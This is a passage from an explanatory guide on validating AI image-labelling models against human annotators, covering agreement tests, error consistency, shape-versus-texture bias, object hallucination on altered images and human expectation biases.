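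Human agreement is the wrong standard when a better one, such as a biopsy, can establish what an image shows. It is also a poor standard when people barely agree with each other. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that gave random labels never passed their test when alpha among the human annotators was above 0.1, but it sometimes passed when alpha was lower. They recommend using the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2.

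Comparing a person with the majority vote can also be unfair to the model. If the vote includes the person's own label, that label will sometimes decide the "correct" answer, while the model's label never does.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, avoid this problem by leaving out one person at a time. Their test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

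1. Set aside one person, say Ann. For each image, find the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as Ann, and the share who gave the same label as the model.
2. Let ρ<sub>model</sub> be the share of images on which the model is at least as close to the others as Ann is, and ρ<sub>Ann</sub> the share on which Ann is at least as close as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Choose an allowance, ε, for the higher cost of human work. The model beats Ann if ρ<sub>model</sub> is greater than ρ<sub>Ann</sub> − ε by a statistically significant margin.
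4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several overlapping tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

The first step compares numerical ratings by the distance between scores instead of by exact matches, and compares written descriptions by how similar they are in meaning.

Suppose the model and Ann tie on 85 of 100 images, the model is closer on seven, and Ann is closer on eight. Then ρ<sub>model</sub> is 0.92 and ρ<sub>Ann</sub> is 0.93. With an allowance of 0.1, the model only has to be clearly above 0.83, so it wins, but it would not win without the allowance. "Beating" Ann therefore means being better than Ann, or worse by no more than the allowance.

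The result depends heavily on this allowance. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more. Below 0.05, the models they examined failed on nearly every dataset, and above 0.3 they passed on nearly every one. The suggested values let a model fall further short of experts than of crowd workers. This makes sense for the budget but is risky if mistakes have serious consequences. A project should choose the allowance in advance and justify it by the consequences of errors as well as labour costs.

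#### Results on images

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on two image tasks with models from 2024. In the first, six undergraduates had scored skin lesions on five features. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six students overall, GPT-4o mini beat four, Gemini 1.5 Flash beat one, and GPT-4o beat none. All four models passed the test on the two colour features, a bluish glow and the number of colours, but none passed it on asymmetry or the irregularity of the border. A project could therefore have used a model for the colour labels and people for the shape labels. But the models were compared with trained students, so these results don't show that any of the models could replace a dermatologist.

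The second task was to describe tangrams, abstract figures made of simple shapes, in a few words. The ranking of the two Gemini models reversed, with Flash beating 66% of the crowd workers and Pro beating 8%. Whether Flash passed depended on which software measured the similarity between descriptions. With four programs, it beat 66%, 62%, 42% and 32% of the workers, passing with the first two and failing with the others.

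### Problems with the test, and a successor

The test can pass a useless model when one label is very common. Suppose three people label 100 images, agree completely and find weapons in five. A model that never flags a weapon ties with each person on 95 images and loses on five. The gap of 0.05 is within the allowance for crowd workers, and 100 images are enough for the test to count the model as beating all three people. Something similar happened when Calderon and colleagues tested ratings of text summaries. People gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time, and the small model Mistral gave it 97% of the time. Mistral beat every annotator, although its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with theirs.

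Calderon and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to images whose majority label is rare, so that every label counts equally overall. The useless model in the weapon example then scores 0.5, against 1 for each person, and fails. They also warn that somebody could make a model look good by comparing it with weak annotators. They ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed with one another, so that readers can notice this.

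These tests require each person to label many of the same items as the others, but crowd workers often label only a few and leave. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 annotators rate ten pairs of items each, and found the count of wins uninformative because it had too little data on each person. Omar and colleagues, who include the three people who proposed the original test, found that 11 of their 20 datasets didn't meet the requirements of such tests.

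Their replacement, AltRA-Test, does not depend on who gave each label. A computer draws a random sample of the images, in which the same image can appear more than once, and three human labels for each. It calculates alpha, swaps one of the three labels for the model's, and calculates alpha again. It does this hundreds of times. The model passes if, in at least about 95% of the rounds, alpha falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus the human alpha). The limit on the fall is therefore 0.012 when human alpha is 0.88, and 0.049 when it is 0.51.

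In simulations with 200 items, models that made fewer errors than the simulated people passed the test 98% of the time, while models that made more errors passed less than 5% of the time. With 100 items, the better models still passed 88% of the time. The table shows some results on real images.

| Task | Three people | Two people and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Two people and GPT-5.6 Terra | Two people and Gemma 3 12B |
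|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in tiny photographs (CIFAR-10H) | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Judgements of captions (Flickr8k) | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Facial expressions (FER+) | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Preferences between generated images (T2I-DPO) | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The drops in agreement understate how far a model is from people, because one of the three pairs in each mixed panel is still two people. The panel with GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.74 on CIFAR-10H, which implies an agreement of roughly 0.67 between the model and a person. No model passed on the caption judgements. The preference scores mean little, even where they went up, because people hardly agreed with each other.

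CIFAR-10H has official labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the test's results against them. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of these passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works on simple objects, but it can't be checked this way on tasks without official labels.

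Neither AltRA-Test nor the original test can detect errors that the model shares with the human annotators. Both compare the model with one typical person rather than a pooled panel, such as the eight workers who tagged each COCO image. For response labels, a model can pass by always giving the popular answer, which hides the real spread of opinion. Omar and colleagues propose a stricter version for such cases, which also fails a model that raises agreement by more than the allowance.

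### Agreement between models

Two models can agree on a label and both be wrong, so their agreement is not a substitute for human labels, even though human labels are expensive. Two copies of the weapon model would have a kappa of 1 with each other, and both would miss the same 30 weapons. Different models can share mistakes too, especially if they learned from similar data. Error consistency is the extent to which two observers err on the same images, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce.

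*On the Limits of Scale* hints that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 share a tendency to attribute wrong answers to the test question less often than people do. The human majority attributed 15.7% of the wrong answers to the question, compared with 10.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.6% for GPT-5.4. Part of the gap may come from the sample that people checked, which deliberately included extra items that one of the models had attributed to the question.

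Ye and colleagues used models for a larger job, labelling the abilities required by tasks in published tests of vision-language models. The models worked from the papers rather than from pictures. On 864 tasks involving still images, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with an average kappa of 0.68 across the abilities. They chose different sets of abilities for 500 of the tasks, and a third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, settled those. A person then checked 71 of the disputed tasks and agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol at a kappa of 0.58.

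These two figures don't show that models agree with one another better than with people, because the 0.68 covers all 864 tasks, including the easy ones, while the 0.58 covers only disputed tasks. The sample also favoured the strongest disputes, which made up 58% of the 71 tasks but only 26% of the 500. This probably lowered the human figure. But the person looked at the models' labels before settling on a final answer, which may have raised it.

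The check also left out the 364 tasks on which the first two models gave identical answers, so it would have missed any mistake they shared. A project that uses agreement between models to decide which labels to trust should have people check a random sample of the agreed labels as well as the disputed ones.

### When the prompt or the model changes

Whether a model passes depends on the prompt. In Calderon and colleagues' summary-rating task, GPT-4o mini beat none of the annotators when the prompt contained only instructions. With four rated examples in the prompt, it beat 77% of them on average. The examples seem to have shown the model how people used the scale. It gave the top score for consistency 31% of the time without them and 84% of the time with them, close to the human rate of 89%. Asking a model to reason step by step was less reliable than giving it examples, and made results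 worse in 45% of cases.

Newer models' results still depend on the prompt. Omar and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna on 17 text and image datasets. It passed on 29% of them when asked to reason step by step, and on 53% when the researchers took a majority vote over several kinds of prompt. Across all models, 35% of model-dataset pairs passed with step-by-step reasoning, and 47% passed when each model used its best prompt. The 47% figure has the same weakness as the grading study, because the researchers chose the best prompt after seeing the results.

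*It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) reports that irrelevant context accompanying an image makes vision-language models' judgements less stable. In a labelling job, such context might be a file name or a user's caption, so the test should include these only if the real job does.

One way to measure the effect of wording is to give the model several paraphrases of the same instructions and calculate kappa between the resulting sets of labels. If these sets agree less than two people's labels do, the labels depend too much on how the instructions were phrased. Running the same prompt twice shows how much of the variation is random.

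A new model version needs to be tested again, even if it is better in general. On CIFAR-10H, both of the GPT-5.6 models that Omar and colleagues tried agreed less well with human annotators than Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller model from 2025. Providers may also change a hosted model without changing its name. A project should use a dated version where the provider offers one, keep a set of human-labelled images that it never uses for tuning, and repeat the test on them whenever the model changes and at regular intervals in between.

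A test should compare the labels themselves as well as the scores. An old and a new version of a weapon-detection model could each find 20 of the same 50 weapons, with no overlap between the two sets of 20. Their recall would be identical, but if a project switched versions halfway through a dataset, the label "weapon" would mean something different in each half.

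## Where machine vision departs from human vision

A model and a person can be equally accurate and still get different images wrong. This difference matters to anyone who wants to combine their labels, use one to check the other, or predict where the mistakes will be. Vision researchers have studied it mainly with altered pictures, such as silhouettes and scrambled photographs, because both people and models make many mistakes on them.

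### Which images each gets wrong

The usual measure is error consistency, which is Cohen's kappa calculated on whether each answer was right or wrong. Suppose two observers are each right on 90% of the images. If their errors are unrelated, they are both right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. If they actually match on 86%, their error consistency is (0.86 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.22. In a set of 100 images, each would make ten errors and they would share three of them, compared with one expected by chance.

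*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out that the measure ignores which wrong answer each observer gave. If a person mistakes the outline of a bear for a dog and a model mistakes it for a chair, the measure counts this as a shared error. The measure also needs fairly hard images, because observers who get everything right have no errors to compare.

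Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared ten people with networks trained on ImageNet. Each person saw a picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 everyday categories. Some pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. On these, pairs of people had an average error consistency of 0.33. ResNet-50, a widely used network, and CORnet-S, which was modelled on the primate visual system, each scored only 0.07 with people. The two networks scored 0.71 with each other, which means they made much the same mistakes despite their different designs.

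A year later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) reported a larger study, in which 90 people made 85,120 judgements in a darkened laboratory on 17 sets of sketches, silhouettes, noisy images and other distorted pictures. The best of the 52 models were now more accurate than people on most of the sets. They still made different errors from people, and most models shared errors with one another even when their training methods were quite different. But models trained on far more images often made errors closer to human ones.

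The same was still true of most models in 2026, with a few exceptions. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) gave 80 silhouettes to 45 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and compared their answers with those of ten people from an earlier experiment. The people were right 72% of the time on average, and 34 of the models did better. Error consistency between pairs of people averaged 0.49. Only four of the 34 models reached that level when compared with the people. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the median for the other 30 models was about 0.38. Error consistency with people varied widely among models with similar accuracy, sometimes even among those from the same company.

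These scores are imprecise because they come from only 80 images, and the human standard varies widely, with pairs of people scoring from 0.15 to 0.81. The scores also depend on the pictures used. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of unfamiliar kinds of image, found values between 0.15 and 0.45 for models and people, but these can't be compared directly with the silhouette scores.

The accuracy comparison also favours the models more than a labelling job would. The researchers flashed each picture for a fraction of a second and then showed a noise pattern to limit further processing by the brain. A paid annotator can look at a silhouette for as long as necessary.

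### Texture and shape

When software covers the outline of a cat with elephant skin, most people still see a cat, but the standard networks of 2018 usually labelled it an elephant. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested people and convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the dominant type of vision model, on 1,280 such pictures. Among answers that named one of the two objects, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and the network ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time. The researchers then trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless for identifying the object. After this training, it chose the shape 81% of the time, so the original preference came largely from the training images.

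Later researchers criticised the test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture often covered the background as well as the object, which gave the networks more texture to use. The "texture" also included colours and pieces of outline, and people answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have made them more likely to choose the shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) adds that many of the pictures are hard for anyone to recognise, and that the score hides this because it is a ratio. A model that names the shape in 8 pictures out of 100 and the texture in 2 gets the same 80% as a model that names the shape in 80 and the texture in 20.

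Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. Twenty people and a range of models classified 800 photographs in their original form, with the texture smoothed away, in greyscale, or cut into square tiles and shuffled. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| Observer | Texture smoothed | 9 tiles shuffled | 36 tiles shuffled | Greyscale |
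|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% | 98.4% |

Cutting an image into 36 small tiles and shuffling them keeps most of the texture but breaks up the parts of an object, such as a wheel or an ear. A network that relied on texture should have coped well, but the basic ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relied mainly on the shapes of small parts. CLIP, which learned from images and their accompanying text, came close to people on every measure. But these were easy pictures, most of them chosen because a ResNet-50 classified them with great confidence, so the match may be looser on cluttered scenes.

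The features a network relies on also depend on its training images. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 depended more on colour when trained on medical images and more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite images. An experiment with photographs of cats and chairs is therefore weak evidence about a model that labels tissue samples or farmland.

#### Vision-language models

On the original cat-and-elephant pictures, vision-language models have fallen between the old networks and people in their preference for shape. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested models from the period of GPT-4V. When the models answered multiple-choice questions, their preference for shape ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. Changing the prompt moved one model between 49% and 72%, still well below the human 96%.

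In a newer study, *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested more kinds of conflict. They combined different objects in one picture in seven ways and collected ten human answers for every picture. For instance, they might place a dog to the left of a clock, or write "clock" across a photograph of a dog. For another conflict, they merged the blurred, large-scale structure of one photograph with the fine detail of another. The question was which option best described the image. The table shows how often people and three open models chose the first of the two objects.

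| Conflict | People | Gemma 4 12B | InternVL3.5 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 51.2% | 72.2% | 47.2% | 53.3% |
| Top or bottom | 50.5% | 69.1% | 34.8% | 62.3% |
| Foreground or background | 59.5% | 51.9% | 54.4% | 52.9% |
| Coarse structure or fine detail | 79.5% | 44.1% | 60.4% | 55.8% |
| Pictured object or written word | 67.5% | 93.4% | 56.7% | 88.0% |

The models differ from one another as much as they differ from people, so a project could not use a single correction for all of them. The clearest difference they share is that they chose coarse structure less often, at most 61.0% of the time compared with 79.5% for people. Viewing conditions may explain part of this gap, because people see more of the coarse structure when a picture is small or far away.

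Written words matter in practice because many images online carry captions, logos or watermarks. The smallest Qwen3.5 model chose the object over the word only 29.4% of the time, well below the human figure, while the largest did so 96.5% of the time, well above it. Most other preferences changed little with model size.

A prompt can correct some of these preferences. After a search for good wording, all four models tested could report the left half, the right half, the object or the written word at least 96% of the time when told to. Prompts worked much less well for coarse structure and fine detail, where the models gave the requested answer 48% to 68% of the time. Giving the models five worked examples rarely helped. With written words, the models usually described the pattern in the examples correctly but didn't follow it.

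To find out why, Gavrikov and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify each object from the models' internal numbers. The classifiers identified the left and right objects almost perfectly, but were right at most 72% of the time for coarse structure and fine detail. A prompt can't do much when so little of this information reaches the part of the model that processes the prompt. The researchers had much more success adding learned inputs to the image encoder, which a project can do with an open model but usually not with a hosted one.

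The models were also very confident in their answers. In the conflict between object and word, Gemma 4 12B gave the less likely of the two objects shown an average of about 2% of their combined probability, while people split roughly two to one. A project that uses a model's uncertainty to find ambiguous images would therefore miss many of these, and the model's probabilities are a poor substitute for the split of votes among several people.

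### Changes that only one of them notices

Some alterations to an image are too slight for people to notice but change a model's answer. Geirhos and colleagues (2021) describe this as one of the most striking weaknesses of convolutional networks compared with human vision. Training on altered images makes networks more resistant, but networks that had received more of this training did worse on images with ordinary damage such as noise, and turning an image by 90 degrees led to a 50% drop in accuracy. Some uploaders try to fool the models used in content moderation, though nobody does this in most labelling jobs.

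Conversely, people sometimes see an obvious difference between pictures that doesn't change a model's answer. In their 2018 paper, Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, without information about how distant patches fitted together. The right ImageNet category was still among its top five predictions 70% of the time, against 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Moving large pieces of a picture around would make little difference to the output of a network like this. Vision-language models can have a related problem. In their 2026 study, Gavrikov and colleagues cite earlier work in which the image encoder turned visibly different pictures into nearly identical lists of numbers. If this happens with two pictures that need different labels, rewording the question won't help.

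The choice of test images can create a difference between people and machines. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) re-examines a study in which researchers cropped or blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer name the object. At the last step, the share of people who were right fell by 0.71 on average, while the machines' score fell by only 0.14. The original researchers took this as a sign that people use visual features that machines lack. But when photographs were cropped until a machine could no longer recognise the object, the machine's score dropped sharply and people's scores dropped only slightly. People and machines were each sensitive to small changes near their own limits. A test set made up of images that people found difficult will therefore leave out images that are difficult only for machines.

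### Which things look alike

Labelling also involves deciding which images belong together. Projects use models to group similar pictures, remove near-duplicates and search for more examples of a category. All three tasks depend on the model's measure of similarity matching human judgment.

The odd-one-out task is one way to measure how machine vision differs from human vision. A person sees three objects and picks the one least like the others. Choosing the hammer from a hammer, an apple and a pear means treating the apple and the pear as the most similar pair. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) used 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 objects in THINGS, a collection of object photographs. They also simulated the task for VGG-16, an ImageNet-trained network from 2014. For each set of three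 images, they found the pair with the most similar internal numbers in the network and counted the remaining image as the odd one out.

The researchers then looked for a small set of properties that could predict the choices. Each object got a score of zero or more on each property, and the method favoured scores of zero so that only a few properties described each object. It found 68 properties for people and 70 for the network. Two experts judged that most of the human properties concerned meaning, such as being food or technology. The network had more properties that concerned appearance, such as being round, green or stringy, or that mixed appearance with meaning. Four other networks showed the same tendency.

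A model's choices can therefore match people's for a different reason. It may group limes with lettuce because both are green, and the difference would show only when a green toy turned up in the same group. VGG-16 is an old network, though, and newer models do better at the task. Athreya and Malladi gave their models 500 sets of three THINGS images. CLIP matched the most common human choice 50% of the time, and ten of the 23 closed models, such as those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, matched it more often. None of the seven small open vision-language models beat 39%, which a model could reach by always picking the same position. People repeat the most common choice about 86% of the time.

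Training on human judgements can bring a model closer to human vision. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) used people's similarity judgements from one dataset to learn a simple adjustment to a network's internal numbers, which also improved agreement with people on two other datasets. The size and design of the networks made essentially no difference to agreement, but the training images and the training goal did. The networks represented concepts such as food and animals well, and others, such as sports equipment, badly. But closer agreement about similarity doesn't guarantee better labels. A model may group a terrier with other terriers, as people do, and still name the wrong breed.

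Human similarity judgements aren't always a reliable standard either. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, asked 115 people which of two pairs was more alike, using pictures, words or both. On the picture questions, five models from the CLIP and SigLIP families matched the majority choice 58.5% to 63.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But people hardly agreed with one another. When exactly two people had answered the same question, they gave the same answer only 52.8% of the time (kappa 0.06). This figure covers words as well as pictures, but it suggests that many of the questions had no clear answer, so the benchmark can't yet show how far these models are from human judgement.

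### Is the gap closing?

These experiments may show that models become more like people as they grow and learn from more data. The 2021 study supports this, as do CLIP's results on shuffled photographs and the four recent models whose errors on silhouettes resemble a person's as closely as another person's do. The experiments may instead show that models can match people's accuracy while reaching their answers differently. The 30 models that beat people on the silhouettes without sharing their pattern of errors support this, as does the models' weaker preference for coarse structure.

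There is better evidence that machine vision becomes more human-like with more training data than with bigger networks. Larger training sets made models' errors more like human ones in many of the 2021 tests, while Muttenthaler and colleagues found that bigger networks were no closer to human similarity judgements. Athreya and Malladi also found sharp differences between models of similar accuracy. A buyer therefore can't assume that a newer or more accurate model will make mistakes that are more like a person's, although some do.

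The two readings lead to different expectations about where labels will go wrong. If a model sees much as people do, it will mostly mislabel images that people also find hard, and a reviewer could spot many of those by eye. *Perspective* (Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) offers some support for this. In the study, people identified 10,000 atypical images and explained what was unusual about them, such as a strange setting, a hidden object or an odd camera angle. Commercial image classifiers struggled with these images, and when the researchers examined how other models reached their answers, the reasons largely matched the human ones.

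If a model works differently from human vision, it will make some mistakes on images that look easy to people, and a reviewer who checks only the difficult ones will miss them. Most of the models tested on silhouettes differed from human vision to some degree. It is safer to assume that a new model does too, and to include ordinary-looking images in any check.

A model with human-like errors suits projects aimed at predicting how people will interpret a picture at a glance. But if the goal is to find out what the picture shows, an equally accurate model whose errors differ from people's is more useful alongside a person, because more of the mistakes will show up as disagreements between the two.

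### Errors that repeat and errors that cancel

When several people label the same image, some of their mistakes cancel out. Suppose five people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only when at least three people are wrong, which happens about 0.9% of the time. Running the same model five times on each image helps far less, because the model mostly repeats its mistakes.

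In practice, observers' errors are rarely independent, and error consistency shows how useful a second opinion is. If two observers are both 90% accurate and the first is wrong, the second is also wrong with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × their error consistency. The table applies this formula to the error consistencies that Geirhos and colleagues measured in 2020.

| Pair of observers | Error consistency | Chance that the second also errs |
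|---|---|---|
| Independent observers | 0 | 10% |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.07 | 16% |
| Two people | 0.33 | 40% |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.71 | 74% |

In this example, a second network would repeat about three quarters of the first one's mistakes, while a person would repeat only about a sixth. Geirhos and colleagues noted at the time that combining several networks might bring less benefit than people hoped. The measurements come from old networks and deliberately confusing pictures, so the exact percentages won't hold for current models. On silhouettes, a person would catch fewer of the most human-like models' mistakes than the second row suggests.

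Repeated errors do more damage in larger datasets. A crowd worker who mistakes lakes for the sea may get a few hundred labels wrong, and other workers can outvote that person. A model with the same weakness will repeat the mistake across millions of images, with no other votes to correct it. The annotator who ignored objects behind closed windows had a similar effect on a smaller scale.

Shared errors also do more harm than scattered ones when the labels are used. If a model misses half the deer in foggy photographs, a wildlife survey will seem to show fewer deer in foggy months, and adding a million more photographs won't correct this. People miss deer in fog too, but they miss different ones, so having several people label each photograph recovers some. A new model trained on the first model's labels will also learn to miss deer in fog, whereas scattered mistakes have no such pattern to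 learn.

Repeated errors are at least easier to repair once somebody has found them. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model's errors often shared a feature that people could describe. A reviewer who notices that the model misses deer in fog can search for other foggy photographs and have people relabel them. A tired worker's occasional misclicks can't be found by searching for a particular kind of image, so somebody has to check all of that worker's images again.

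## When annotators report what they expect to see

Vision-language models learn associations from text and pictures, such as that dogs have four legs, or that streets with cars and traffic lights often have buses too. Their answers draw on these associations as well as on the image, and for most pictures both lead to the same answer. When the visual evidence is weak because the object is tiny, half hidden or unusual, the association can determine the answer. People also fill in what they expect to see, but in different situations.

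### Objects that aren't there

Reporting something that isn't in the picture, such as the bus Qwen3-VL added to its list for a street scene, is called object hallucination. Expectation isn't the only cause of false tags. Xie and colleagues trace many of them to category names that are ambiguous, too broad or a poor description of what the dataset means. Rewriting the names can fix those errors, but it won't stop a model from inferring a bus from the traffic.

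The usual way to measure hallucination is to ask a model about one object at a time ("Is there a bus in this image?"), including some that are absent. Vision-language models tend to say yes, so the tester should score the absent objects separately. For the same reason, *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) excludes yes-or-no questions from its test.

The choice of absent objects also matters. Almost any model will say that a kitchen contains no giraffe, but asking about a missing kettle is a harder test. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study that edited common objects out of photographs, asked models whether they were there, and found that the models often said they were.

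### Five-legged dogs

Vo and colleagues altered images of things that models recognise well. They gave 91 animals an extra leg, added a stripe to the Adidas logo, changed the number of stars or stripes on national flags, and removed or swapped pieces on chessboards. They also used game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. They asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

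The five models in the main test, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones they were right 17.05% of the time, and 75.7% of their answers were the expected ones. Yes-or-no questions about illusions, half of which a model can get right by guessing, inflate the 17% figure. Without them, the average is about 11%.

The researchers later added other models. The table shows the share of correct answers for four of the seven subjects.

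| Altered subject | Five main models | GPT-5 | Moondream 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.1% | 4.8% | 74.4% |
| Logos | 6.1% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Flags | 9.3% | 25.8% | 55.0% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% | 84.7% | 35.1% |

Moondream is a tiny model, but its developers trained it to mark the position of each item, and the researchers counted the marks. Another model with this training, Molmo 72B, counted correctly for 90% of the animals when it marked the legs and 49% overall, and it often answered without marking anything. Telling the five main models to locate each leg before counting raised their score on animals only from 2.1% to 2.8%.

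Changing the prompt didn't help much either. Asking the models to double-check their answers raised average accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, and telling them to ignore prior knowledge raised it by 1.9. When the researchers asked two of the models every question five times, the models gave their most common answer 93% of the time. They rated their confidence at 91% on average but were right 18% of the time. Repeating the questions or checking for low confidence would therefore not reveal these errors.

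#### Failing to see or failing to use what is seen

These results could mean that the models don't detect the fifth leg, or that they detect it and answer "four" anyway. To test which, Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of one small model's image encoder. The classifier told five-legged animals from four-legged ones 95% of the time. The complete model, which uses the same encoder, was right 50% of the time and answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. This suggests that the encoder's output contained the information and the language part of the model did not use it. However, the five-legged pictures had been through an extra round of editing, so the classifier may have picked up traces of the editing as well as the legs.

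Another experiment suggests that poor counting also contributes to the errors. The researchers showed o4-mini labelled examples of a normal and a five-legged animal, then told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of its answers giving the normal number fell from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%, because it mostly gave other wrong numbers. With the same help, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%. In a real labelling job, though, nobody can warn the model about each odd picture, because finding them is part of the job.

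### How far newer models have improved

By mid-2026 models did considerably better, but the problem remained. Alzahrani and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8, on 554 image pairs. Each pair had a normal image and an edited one, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Choosing from four possible counts, the models were right on 91.6% of the normal images and 49.5% of the edited ones. In 77% of their errors on the edited images, they chose the usual count.

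The majority vote of 25 people, who saw each picture for a few seconds, scored 98.9% and 97.5%. One person would probably score slightly lower, but not by nearly enough to close the gap.

The scores from 2025 and 2026 aren't directly comparable, because the pictures are different. The multiple-choice format explains little of the improvement, since the newer models still scored 46.8% when they had to supply the number themselves. Some subjects now look largely solved. The 16 models averaged 82% on altered houses and 78% on altered flags, but only 20% on insects and other bugs.

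The models gave the usual number more often when the edit removed something, such as one of a dog's four legs (64% to 67% of the time), than when it added something (22% to 36%). Errors on missing parts are also more worrying for a labelling project, since inspections are often meant to find missing parts.

A model's score on normal images was a poor guide to its score on edited ones. A model can get a normal image right without counting anything. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on normal images, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the edited ones right, while the open model Gemma 4 31B got 64.6% of them right.

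Alzahrani and colleagues also tested what triggers the usual answer. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the name wasn't the cause. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy on the edited images by 4.3 points, which suggests recognising the animal is part of the cause. Warning the models that some images had been altered also added 4.3 points, and letting four of the models reason before answering added 3.8 on average. None of these measures brought the models close to human accuracy.

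#### Elementary visual skills

A model with better basic vision should rely on its associations less often. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured basic vision with 388 puzzles that need little knowledge, such as following a line through a tangle or finding the shadow that matches an object. The sources for the puzzles included textbooks for children under 12. Adults scored 94.1%, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude 4.5 Opus 14.2%. No model scored above 20.5% at counting stacked blocks, which people did perfectly.

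Associations can't explain much of this, because the puzzles have few familiar answers to fall back on. The models failed to extract what they needed from the image. But those scores date from January 2026, and all three companies have since released stronger models. Roboflow, which sells computer-vision tools, ran five vision tasks on which GPT-6 Astra averaged 83.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 74.7% (*Claude Fable 5.1 vs GPT-6 Astra*). These are good results for general visual work, but they don't show how either model handles a three-legged dog. Sonnet 5's results are a reason not to assume that a model with a high average would handle one well.

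### What people expect

People make the same mistake when they hurry. Vo and colleagues showed their animal images to 78 people for between 0.2 and 2 seconds. At 0.2 seconds, people counted the legs of altered animals correctly half the time and gave the normal number 34% of the time. At 2 seconds, they were right 94% of the time and gave the normal number only 5% of the time. The accuracy of a crowd worker who earns more by going faster may well fall between these two levels.

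Psychologists have also found that people searching for a target, such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag, miss it more often when few of the images contain one. "Nothing there" is nearly always the right answer, so after hundreds of harmless bags, searchers tend to give up sooner and need stronger evidence before they say yes. A model that receives each image in a separate request can't be influenced by earlier images. But sending images in batches can have a similar effect, as when GPT-4o tended to give the same label to ten images sent together.

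Stereotypes cause a different kind of human error. In 2021 *The New York Times* ran a quiz that showed readers Google Street View images and asked whether each neighbourhood had voted for Trump or Biden. In *Trucks Don't Mean Trump*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Chen and colleagues (2022) analysed 16.1 million of the guesses. The correct answers came from the election results, whereas in most image datasets they depend on someone's reading of the pictures.

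The researchers trained a model on other street images and combined its predictions with the readers' guesses to estimate the best possible answer for each image. They then found 21 images in the test set where most readers said Trump but the estimate strongly favoured Biden. Only 19% of those neighbourhoods had voted for Trump. Pickup trucks appeared in 71% of the 21 images, compared with 41% of a sample from the whole test set, and all 21 had wide stretches of open sky. The readers presumably saw the trucks correctly but gave them too much weight.

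Individual readers were right 62.7% of the time. The study divides their errors into three parts:

- **Noise, 24.8 points.** Even the best estimate was wrong this often, because a street scene says only so much about an election.
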